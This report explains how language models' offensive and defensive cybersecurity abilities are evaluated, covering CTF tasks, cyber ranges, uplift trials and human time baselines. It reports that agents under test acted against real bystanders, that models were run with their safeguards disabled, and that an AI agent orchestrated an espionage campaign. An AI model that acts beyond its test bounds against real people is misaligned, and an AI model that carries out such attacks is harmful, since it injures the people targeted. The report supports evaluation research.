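# Human behaviour in evaluations of language models' cybersecurity capabilities

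## What cybersecurity evaluations test, and where people come into an attack

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well a language model, alone or with people, performs offensive or defensive security tasks. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes, universities and security firms run others. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs, who should get access to it, and how quickly everyone else should fix their systems.

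The tests have had to become harder quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cybersecurity abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, describes how the tests progressed from conversations with a chat model to security puzzles, and then to attacks on simulated company networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginner tasks.

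Most cybersecurity evaluations test a model against computer systems alone. Real intrusions also involve people. Someone has to choose the victim and pay for the attempt. An employee often lets the attacker in by accident, and whether the attack succeeds may depend on how soon a colleague takes an alert seriously.

### The main forms of test

*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a blog survey of recent tests, finds that most have the same four parts: a vulnerable system inside a sealed environment, the model's starting information, the tools it may use, and a grader that checks the result. The starting information changes the task. A model given only a program's source code has to find an unknown flaw, while one also given a description of the flaw only has to work out how to exploit it.

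Question sets leave out most of this. The model only answers questions, usually multiple-choice, and its score is the share of answers that match the key. One example is the cybersecurity part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues describe its coverage as running from scouting a victim to what an attacker does after breaking in. They also warn that public questions can end up in training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory. Naming the right technique also doesn't show that a model can use it.

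A capture-the-flag task (CTF) requires the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string, the flag, which proves the break-in. The model receives a short description of the objective, some files and often the address of a server. It then works as an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools over many steps with little or no human direction. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. It succeeds only if the string it submits matches the flag.

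*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on language models as attackers. Every paper reported a pass-or-fail rate, six also tracked progress through intermediate steps, and all but two had the model attack single computers. A pass-or-fail score of zero does not distinguish a model that never found the flaw from one that found it but could not build the attack.

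Cybench, a widely used set of 40 tasks from four human competitions, shows how quickly a CTF benchmark can become outdated. In the original tests of eight models, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance. Mythos has since completed all of them, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, so Cybench can no longer separate the leading models. AISI's own suite is a better current example of a CTF benchmark. Its tasks range from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level.

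A cyber range is a simulated network large enough for a multi-step attack or defence. Testers give the model a starting position, attack tools and a goal. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups those steps into nine milestones, so that testers can measure progress even when an attempt fails. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

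The newest range, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is harder because it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Models began with network access but no account in the company's Windows system, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research division's administrator. The two OpenAI models in the title did this in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled; the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. The range also had no real users and nobody to respond to an alarm.

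In a scored dialogue, the model exchanges messages with a simulated victim, a second language model playing a person, and tries to persuade it. The model starts with a goal and some facts about that person. It succeeds if the simulated victim gives in or if a grader rates the attempt as convincing. This format suits social engineering, which means using deception or pressure to get a person to act against their own or their organisation's security.

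The nearest current example is *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from the security firm Irregular. It builds exchanges between the model and simulated employees into longer attack scenarios. The employees differ in security awareness, and the model has to keep its story consistent from one exchange to the next. The draft describes the design but reports no scores. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the simulated employees decide much as real ones do.

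In some trials with human participants, researchers set the same tasks to people with and without access to a model, and compare how many finish and how fast. The difference is the model's uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, run for the research organisation RAND, with 157 participants and three chains of attack tasks. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) applies the method to defence, setting out a study of freelance developers who repair vulnerable code. It plans for 60 participants in a crossover design, where each person works both with and without the model. In phishing experiments, the participants are the people who receive the deceptive messages.

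### Four roles and a fictional intrusion

People can enter an attack, or a test of one, in four roles. The operator directs the model or agent, as either an attacker or a tester. The target is the person the attack tries to deceive or influence. The defender is the person or team that detects the attack and responds to it. In larger organisations this is often a security operations centre (SOC), which monitors systems and investigates alerts. The bystander, a role found only in tests, is a real person outside the test whom the tested agent reaches anyway. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that agents took sustained action against real people during one of its evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* dates the incident to July 2026.

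Take a fictional company, Calder Optics, with 300 employees and a set of lens designs that a rival would pay for.

The first person involved in an attack is the operator, who picks Calder over other firms, pays for a model and tells an agent to gather public information about the company. He also uses judgement in small ways, such as noticing that the agent has confused Calder with another firm of the same name. A model-against-machine test measures none of this, because the testers have already chosen the system and written the objective.

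In a hypothetical phishing attack, Ines, who handles supplier invoices, receives a message that she finds slightly odd. She is busy, and after an hour she gives away her password. Whether this step succeeds depends on her workload, her suspicion, and whether a colleague sits close enough to ask. A range like Zero Energy doesn't test it, since the model already has network access when the run starts. Missotten and colleagues count phishing among the ways attackers frequently get in, and among the hardest to simulate reliably. If testers staged this step with a live internet connection, the agent might search for Ines, find a real woman of that name and write to her. A score that counts only progress towards the objective would not show that the agent had contacted a bystander.

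The agent signs in with the password and sets up a way to get back in later. A test can now record the commands it ran, the time they took and the first milestone it reached. On Wednesday Ines, uneasy about the message, mentions it to the IT desk. The person the agent targeted has now given a warning, which can't happen on a network without users.

Over the next nine days the agent works its way from Ines's computer to a file server and on to the research network. That is not especially slow. Missotten and colleagues cite an industry figure of 11 days for the median time that intruders stayed undetected in 2024. Ranges measure this part of an attack best, because each new machine under the agent's control can count as a step. On the fourth night an unusual sign-in raises an alert. The analyst on duty in Calder's SOC assumes it is a salesman working abroad and closes the alert, which lets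 the attack continue. In The Last Ones the same sign-in would not have counted against the model, because AISI did not penalise actions that would trigger alerts.

Finally the agent starts copying the designs. The analyst notices the volume, links it to Ines's report, and cuts the connection after the agent has copied a third of the files. The operator has to decide whether a third is worth selling or to try again. Under Zero Energy's rules, the run would have counted as solved earlier, when the agent obtained the administrator's password hash, and neither the analyst's intervention nor the missing two thirds would appear in the result.

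### Which people each form contains

A tester always writes the instruction and starts the run, so "absent" under "operator" in the table means that nobody in an attacker's position steers the model afterwards.

| Form of test | Current example | Operator | Target | Defender | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | WMDP | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| CTF task | AISI's CTF suite | absent | absent | absent | absent |
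| Cyber range | Zero Energy | absent | absent | absent (protective software only) | absent by design |
| Scored dialogue | CyScenarioBench | absent | simulated | absent (monitoring software reacts) | absent by design |
| Trial with human participants | the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues | real | absent (real in phishing experiments) | absent | absent |

Some rows have exceptions. CVE-Bench, a set of 40 real flaws in web applications, includes attacks that only work if somebody visits a malicious page, and the test environment simulates that victim's behaviour. In some CTF competitions, teams defend their own systems while attacking everyone else's, so the defender is real. Happe and Cito consider that format more realistic but complex to organise, which probably explains why researchers mostly build on separate puzzles. In any row, an absent bystander can become a real one if the agent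 has an internet connection.

Testers themselves now complain about the lack of active defenders in evaluations. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that models are close to exhausting tests on passive systems, and that relevant assessments will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They concede that such tests cost much more to build and that their results will depend on the defenders' skill.

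### Elicitation, and three quantities that look alike

A score also depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Testers may allow more time, supply better tools, rewrite the software around the model (its harness) or switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse.

The harness can matter more than the model. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports results from MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks. Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of them with the best earlier harness, and in 37 with Incalmo, a harness that imitates human experts by separating planning from execution.

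More time helps some models but not others. In ExploitGym, models try to produce working attacks on 898 real vulnerabilities. Raising the time limit from two hours to six increased Claude Mythos's successes from 157 to 204, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first half hour. On AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). Extra tools help less reliably. On Cybench, web search and a persistent terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score but lowered GPT-4o's.

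A model's failure under one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it cannot do the task, and its success partly reflects the testers' own skill. For example, Incalmo's design includes human knowledge of how to run an intrusion, which contributes to the score attributed to the model.

Even a well-elicited score measures only the share of tasks that the model completes by itself under test conditions. A person's score with the model also depends on whether that person asks useful questions, spots wrong answers and keeps going. The two RAND studies show how much these scores can differ. Participants in the trial almost never completed the harder chains, even with help from chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent running newer Claude models, and it solved each in under an hour while a person did little more than deal with hung processes. Because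 the models had improved in the meantime, the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from taking the person out of the work.

An attack's success against people is a third quantity. For an attack like the one on Calder, let *a* be the probability that an employee lets the attacker in, *b* the probability that the model can then complete the technical work if nobody interferes, and *c* the probability that the defenders fail to stop it in time. One attempt succeeds with probability

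*a* × *b* × *c*,

where each factor assumes that the earlier ones have gone the attacker's way. A run on Zero Energy bears on *b*, and only for that network. Suppose *b* is 1, as the latest results there might suggest, and take invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.5 for *c*. One attempt in ten then succeeds.

A better model could also raise *a* by writing more persuasive messages, or *c* by working faster than the SOC can react, and a test of *b* would not measure either change. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre raised the point about *c* when AISI published the Zero Energy result. He cautioned against reading it as proof that a model could evade a capable security operations team, Help Net Security reports. Some attacks do not depend on *a*. An attacker who gets in through an unpatched server does not need Ines to do anything, so the outcome depends on *b* and *c*.

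## How much a model helps the person who runs an attack

The operator in the Calder attack chose the victim, directed the agent and caught some of its mistakes. Whether a model makes such a person more dangerous depends on what they could have done without it. Uplift trials try to measure the difference a model makes, and they found little clear benefit from the chatbots of 2024 and 2025. Agents have since solved some of the same tasks with almost no human help, and it is no longer obvious what a trial should compare.

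### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually sort volunteers by skill first, because an average over everyone could hide that beginners benefit a lot and professionals not at all. The sorting is often rough. For a trial at Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) relied on volunteers' own accounts of their experience. Anyone without a background in professional hacking, hacking competitions or the relevant certificates counted as a novice. Even novices had to know how to use a Linux terminal, which rules out most of the public.

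Within each tier, evaluators should randomly choose who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might choose the model, and their advantage would look like an effect of the model.

The control group should have whatever an attacker would have without the model, normally a browser and a search engine. If the control group had no tools, the model would get credit for facts that anyone can look up.

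Participants also need some instruction. Those who have never seen the test's software may fail for reasons unrelated to the attack, but after long training in how to question the model, they would no longer be real beginners. Meta's staff introduced the tools but gave no advice on how much to use the model.

Participants also worked under a time limit, which was one hour per task in Meta's study and eight hours in the RAND trial. Someone who would have finished in the ninth hour counts as a failure, but perhaps shouldn't, because a real attacker can take weeks.

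The main outcome is usually completion. If *p*₁ is the share of people who complete the task with the model and *p*₀ the share who complete it without, then

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Suppose 30 of 50 people succeed with the model and 20 of 50 succeed without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points. Someone writing a press release could describe the same result as "50% more successes", which sounds larger.

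Completion is a crude measure when few people finish, so researchers also record how many intermediate steps people reach and how long each step takes. Comparing average times only among people who finished can mislead, even when participants were randomly assigned. A model may help some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, and their slow times then raise the average for the group with the model. Survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine, avoids this problem by including people who have not finished and counting them as still working when time runs out.

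### Meta's trial of 2024

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, ran an early experiment of this kind in June 2023, in which people with differing amounts of hacking experience completed cyber war games. Meta's trial a year later is better documented, and its design shows how easily other influences can be confused with the model's effect.

Of 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 finished, half of them experts and half novices. Each person attacked two practice machines, which the training service that hosted them rated easy. In the first hour, they had a search engine. In the second hour, they also had Llama 3 405B, the largest of the Llama 3 models, in a chat window with its safeguards removed. They could copy text between the chat and their terminal, but the model couldn't run anything itself.

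Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases: finding the running services, identifying a weakness, getting in, and gaining full control. The 31 novices had one hour without the model and one hour with it, and could have completed 124 phases in each. They completed 32 without the model and 39 with it. That is 22% more, but the share of possible phases completed rose only from 26% to 31%. No novice gained full control in either hour. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model.

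Neither change was statistically significant. For novices the *p*-value was 0.34, which means if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

All participants used the model in the second hour. They attacked the machines in random order, which controls for one machine being harder but not for the practice they gained in the first hour. They may also have been tired by then, or late for a meeting if the session overran. One participant waited for the model to finish its long answers because he thought the observers wanted the complete output. Some of these influences would make the model look more helpful and others less, and the trial cannot separate them from the model's effect.

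The volunteers' own impressions were more favourable than the results. Twenty-two of the 31 novices felt that they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. Those who reported more benefit had hardly saved more time than the others (all correlations were below 0.2), so a survey of users' impressions would be a poor substitute for a trial.

### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the larger trial from RAND to find out how much models help attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran the attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026, covering network operations, operating-system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Half the participants had access to AI and half did not, which avoided a problem in Meta's trial, where participants could do better on their second attempt because they had practised on the first.

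The models were much stronger than Llama 3. They included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times faster. Neither speed difference was statistically significant, and both have the problem described above because they compare only people who finished. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

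The novices' advantage was largest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to carry on, but helped less with the later work. The trial can't separate the effects of skill and encouragement. Either could matter outside a laboratory, because a beginner who gets past the first hour may keep trying. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

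Refusals also affected the results. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards in place, as the public would use them. Meta had removed the safeguards, and AISI disabled them for Zero Energy. An attacker with a copy of a model without safeguards, or a reliable way around its refusals, might gain more than RAND's participants did.

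### Why an 18-point difference may not be significant

An 18-point rise is probably substantial if it is real, but the small number of participants makes that hard to tell. Splitting 157 people into two equal tiers, and each tier into a group with AI and a group without, leaves about 40 people in each group.

Take an illustrative case with 40 novices per group. Suppose that 20% succeed without a model and 38% with one. Only the gap of 18 points resembles RAND's result; the two rates are invented. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample of people to another, is

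√(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 40) ≈ 0.099.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −1.5 to 37.5 points. It includes zero, so the result is not significant by the usual standard. But it also includes effects up to about twice the estimate, so it would be a serious mistake to take "not significant" to mean "no effect".

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect that really exists. With 40 people per group, a true rise from 20% to 38% would come out significant only about 44% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires

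*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.18² ≈ 96 people per group.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more participants. A trial would need about 1,100 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 25%, which is roughly what the 5-point figure for technical participants might represent. Nobody is likely to recruit that many people with security training and keep each of them for eight hours.

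The claim that novices gain more than technical participants is even less certain, because it compares two gains that are each uncertain. With the same invented baseline and 40 people in every group, the difference between gains of 18 and 5 points is 13 points, give or take 27. Aguirre and colleagues appropriately claim only "limited evidence" for it.

The harder chains also show no significant difference, but the estimate there is fairly precise. If none of 40 people with a model complete a chain, the true completion rate is probably below about 7% (a one-sided 95% limit). This indicates that chatbots of 2025 did not enable ordinary users to complete a difficult attack. It doesn't show whether people with AI got closer to completing one than people without it.

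### The same tasks without the participants

In their June 2026 retest, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 on the same challenges. It solved each one in under an hour. Model charges for all the challenges totalled less than $20, and the instructions contained no real security knowledge.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That seems likely to be right for many people, but it is a prediction about people from a test with no new participants. To see what is missing, let *g* be the share of novices who would get the agent running and keep it going until it finished. If the agent always succeeds once that happens, then *p*₁ equals *g*, and

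uplift = *g* − *p*₀.

On the harder chains, *p*₀ was close to zero, so the uplift would be roughly *g*. The retest didn't measure *g*, because RAND's researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a stuck process. A novice might wait for hours or decide that the agent had failed. Some people would not manage to install the agent at all. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this barrier but expect it to shrink, partly because chatbots can explain the installation.

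Even if *g* were measured, it would combine the benefit of newer models with the benefit of using an agent instead of a chatbot. A trial could separate the two by giving one group the new models as chatbots and another group the same models as agents.

A smaller problem with the times is that a model may not start from a clean machine. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model take advantage of what a different model had already done to the target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a warning about real systems that are only partly repaired after an attack. It also matters for testing, because an agent that inherits a half-finished break-in has an easier task.

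Uplift becomes less informative as agents improve. Once an agent always completes the attack and anyone can start it, *p*₁ is 1 and uplift depends only on *p*₀. A beginner would then have an uplift of nearly 100 percentage points and a specialist very little, although both would be running the same attack. Improving the agent further would not change either figure.

It would then be more useful to ask what the person adds, which requires also testing the model alone on the tasks that people attempt with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this by comparing experts, novices without AI, novices with several models, and the models alone. If the models did better alone than with novices, the novices would be making the results worse. The researchers also catalogued 28 kinds of behaviour in the longer sessions, including how far people deferred to the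 model. A cybersecurity trial could use the same comparisons and catalogue behaviour in the same way.

### Where the operator's skill still counts

At the start of 2026, people who thought attackers still needed skill usually argued that agents broke down without supervision. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and couldn't recover from simple errors until a person stepped in. That is no longer a good general argument, because the strongest models have since worked through Zero Energy alone, in runs that lasted many hours. But Help Net Security reports that AISI didn't measure how much those models would help a human attacker, and that AISI noted a person steering the agent might improve on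 the result.

The most detailed evidence on what people contribute comes from reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to understand malware. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each analysed two small programs, one with a model's help and one without, assigned at random. The models were from the GPT-4o generation. Participants wrote up how they would recover a hidden flag, and two researchers graded the write-ups out of 8 points. The "understanding rate" was the points divided by the minutes spent.

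Novices scored about 0.07 points per minute with a model, up from 0.04 without one, an increase of roughly 98% based on the unrounded rates. The experts' rate hardly changed. With a model, they spent less time on standard algorithms, which it identified immediately, and more on two pieces of custom code.

These novices had two years' experience on average, so the result probably doesn't apply to RAND's beginners. Basque and colleagues also say that novices with a model matched the experts, because a test found no significant difference between them. Several of the same researchers point out in a later paper that such a test can't show that two groups are the same. A study with low statistical power can miss a real difference.

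How people used the model mattered more than how much they used it. Among the ten fastest participants with a model, nine asked all their questions about a piece of code the first time they looked at it, then moved on. The ten slowest asked about twice as many questions per function. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities was associated with lower understanding scores. Struggling participants may have been more likely to turn to this feature, but it also did direct harm in some cases. Three participants reported a flaw that did not exist after the model suggested it, and each spent more than twice the average time on that code.

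Experts were affected too. In its summary of the study, EURECOM, a French engineering school where one of the researchers works, compares the result with a trial by the research organisation METR. Experienced programmers in that trial were 19% slower with AI tools, largely because they had to check and undo the output. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports figures from a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, which suggest instead that skilled teams gain the most. However, the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the figures come from the company that ran the event.

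In the later paper, *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone, and graded the models on the seven points that cover specific parts of each program. They compared the models with the ten people who did best on each program, chosen from everyone who had attempted it, with or without a model's help.

| | First program: mean score (of 7) | Second program: mean score (of 7) |
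|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues tested whether they could rule out that a model was more than one point worse than the people, a result that can support a claim of parity. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed this test on both programs. They took about 11 minutes on each program, while the people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. On tasks this small, a person using one of these models can add little beyond deciding to start it.

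The operator's experience still matters with weaker models. Seventeen of the runs scored zero, and in about 70% of those the model barely examined the program before writing a full and largely invented account of it. An experienced analyst would probably notice, but a novice might act on the account.

A skilled person can also get more from a model by preparing the material it works on. Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to request code piece by piece, and 6.8 when it received the whole decompiled program at once. Somebody who knew to do this could get an excellent result from a model on their own computer, where no AI company could monitor its use. But they could also write a script for this step, and others could then use it without knowing the technique.

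Both programs had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code, and real software is often far larger. Doria and colleagues checked whether each of 4,000 real programs would fit within the million tokens that a model can read at once. Even in decompiled form, between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs in each group were too big. For those, a person or a better-designed agent has to decide which parts to read.

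### Experts, criminals and a spy campaign

Security firms that tried Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber on real software also reported that the results depended on expertise. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the models worked best for experienced researchers who could tell exploitable flaws from noise. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with the models, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but about 30% of the models' findings were false. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the open-source program Curl, got one low-severity bug and several false alarms.

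Some of these firms sell human expertise, so they have a reason to emphasise it. I still take the false alarms seriously, because Stenberg has no such product to sell and saw the same thing. But false alarms might not hold an attacker back as much. A developer has to investigate every report in case it is true, while an attacker can simply try the supposed flaws and needs only one that works. Axios reports a related argument from Palo Alto's Lee Klarich, that attackers will have less to learn because their work already requires knowing how to exploit software. That holds for professionals, but much less for the novices in RAND's trial.

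Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). A wide range of techniques was once a sign of expertise but apparently no longer is.

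This fits the idea that models level out differences in skill, but it doesn't measure uplift. Anthropic can see what people asked for but can't compare them with the same people working without Claude. It also chose accounts with enough detail to assess, which may favour the more active users. Using a technique is also easier than succeeding with it. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move deeper into a network they had already entered, while 560 used it for preparation such as writing malware.

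The most dangerous users differed from the others in which techniques they asked for and how they organised the work. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100, although its operators used about as many techniques as medium-risk users did. Anthropic's explanation is that the attackers had an AI agent orchestrate the techniques, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026).

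The usual figure for the agent's share of that campaign, repeated for example in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, is 80 to 90% of operations. It comes from Anthropic's account of activity on its own service. Because the figure doesn't account for difficulty, a hundred routine scans count for more than one decision about whom to attack. The few things the operators did themselves may have been the ones that required training.

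The figure also doesn't measure the uplift, because nobody knows what the same group would have achieved without Claude. It does suggest a benefit that none of the trials measured, which is that the same staff can run more attacks. If, for illustration, the percentages applied to working hours and staff time was the group's only limit, operators who did 10 to 20% of the work themselves could run five to ten times as many attacks as before. Their chance of success in each attack might not have risen, in which case a trial that gives every participant one target and eight hours would show no uplift.

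## Human performance as the measure of difficulty

A model's score means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. Evaluators usually express difficulty as the time people need to complete a task. They may take that time from the fastest team in a competition, from professionals they have timed, or from an expert's estimate, and these times can differ widely for the same task.

### Whose time counts

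Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in competition. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In the original tests, described in *Cybench* (2024), first-solve time predicted the results well. Models succeeded in most attempts at tasks that had taken people 11 minutes or less, and no model solved a task that had taken longer without guidance.

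A first-solve time is how long the fastest team took on a challenge, so it depends on how many teams entered. Suppose a typical team needs four hours, and about two thirds of teams would take between two and eight. The fastest team would typically finish in about 85 minutes if 10 teams entered and about 32 minutes if 400 did. A benchmark based on the larger competition would therefore list the same challenge as less than half as long. Cybench takes its tasks from four competitions, so its times may not be comparable even with one another. Several people may also have worked on a challenge at once, in which case a 30-minute solve could represent two hours of combined work.

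Solve times also depend on when the clock starts. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, has published solve times counted from the start of the event. These include any hours a team spent sleeping or working on other challenges first, so they can overstate how long a challenge took.

In recent competitions, the fastest team counted as human may also have used AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in the company's annual contest for business security teams, the median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024 but only 827 minutes after it in 2026. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered accounts for AI agents. The challenges and the competitors also changed, and Hack The Box rightly doesn't attribute the whole drop to AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar change in student competitions.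 For four years, the hardest challenges distinguished between competitors as intended, but this pattern weakened in 2025 and broke down in 2026.

If an AI agent helped set a first-solve time, a new model that matches that time has partly matched another model. Benchmark designers could use older competitions instead, but models are more likely to have seen their solutions in training.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by timing professionals themselves, but the result then depends on whom they recruit. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to spend about ten hours each on the same network. They each found between 3 and 13 valid flaws. A baseline from only one or two of them could make the same model look either superhuman or mediocre.

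As in the uplift trials, an average that includes only the people who finish can mislead. If two of five professionals each finish in six hours and the other three give up after ten, the average is six hours, although most of the group would have needed more than ten.

An expert can estimate how long a task would take people, instead of timing them. This is cheap, and for very long tasks it may be the only affordable option. But an expert who knows where the flaw is can easily underestimate how long someone else would spend looking in the wrong place.

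### From task times to a time horizon

Human times allow evaluators to summarise a model's results on many tasks as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that the model completes half the time. The usual model is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are to base 2, so each step of one is a doubling of task length. When *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero and the probability is one half.

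Take *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 0.6. The model would complete 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and rearrange:

log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 2.31.

The task must therefore be 2.31 halvings shorter than four hours, which is 240 / 2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes. Someone could truthfully report this model's horizon as four hours (at 50% success) or 48 minutes (at 80%), so a horizon is nearly useless without its success rate. The 80% horizon also depends on the slope. With *b* = 1.2 and the same four-hour horizon at 50%, it would be about 108 minutes.

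The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry freely may be satisfied with 50%, because at least one of four independent attempts would then succeed 94% of the time. An attacker whose first failure alerts the victim needs a more reliable model.

Errors in the human times affect the measured horizon. If evaluators overestimate all the times by a factor of two, the horizon also doubles, but its growth rate stays the same. Errors that affect only the long tasks are worse because they change the growth rate too. Suppose the true horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings. If evaluators time the short tasks correctly but overestimate the long ones by a factor of two, they will see growth from one hour to 16 and report a doubling time of three months instead of four.

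### AISI's cyber time horizons

The UK's AISI published its latest figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. It reported 80% horizons on its suite of self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacks on web applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few measured times for any of them.

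In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI doesn't yet know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

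The exact horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 cannot be determined. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Estimating *h* requires some failures, because the curve has to fall at some task length. If a model completes every task up to 12 hours long, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one of 200.

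AISI keeps the token limit partly so that models still fail some tasks, because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do. I think the doubling time is better evidence than any single horizon, though it is still uncertain. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks, which makes it less likely that the fast growth is only an artifact of AISI's own suite.

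### The NeuroGrid competition

Evaluators can also compare models with people directly by entering both in the same competition. At a Hack The Box contest in April 2025, five of eight AI-agent teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best AI team finished just outside the top 20 in a field with 403 human teams, according to CyLab Academy. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude often placed in the top quarter but lagged behind the best teams on the hardest challenges.

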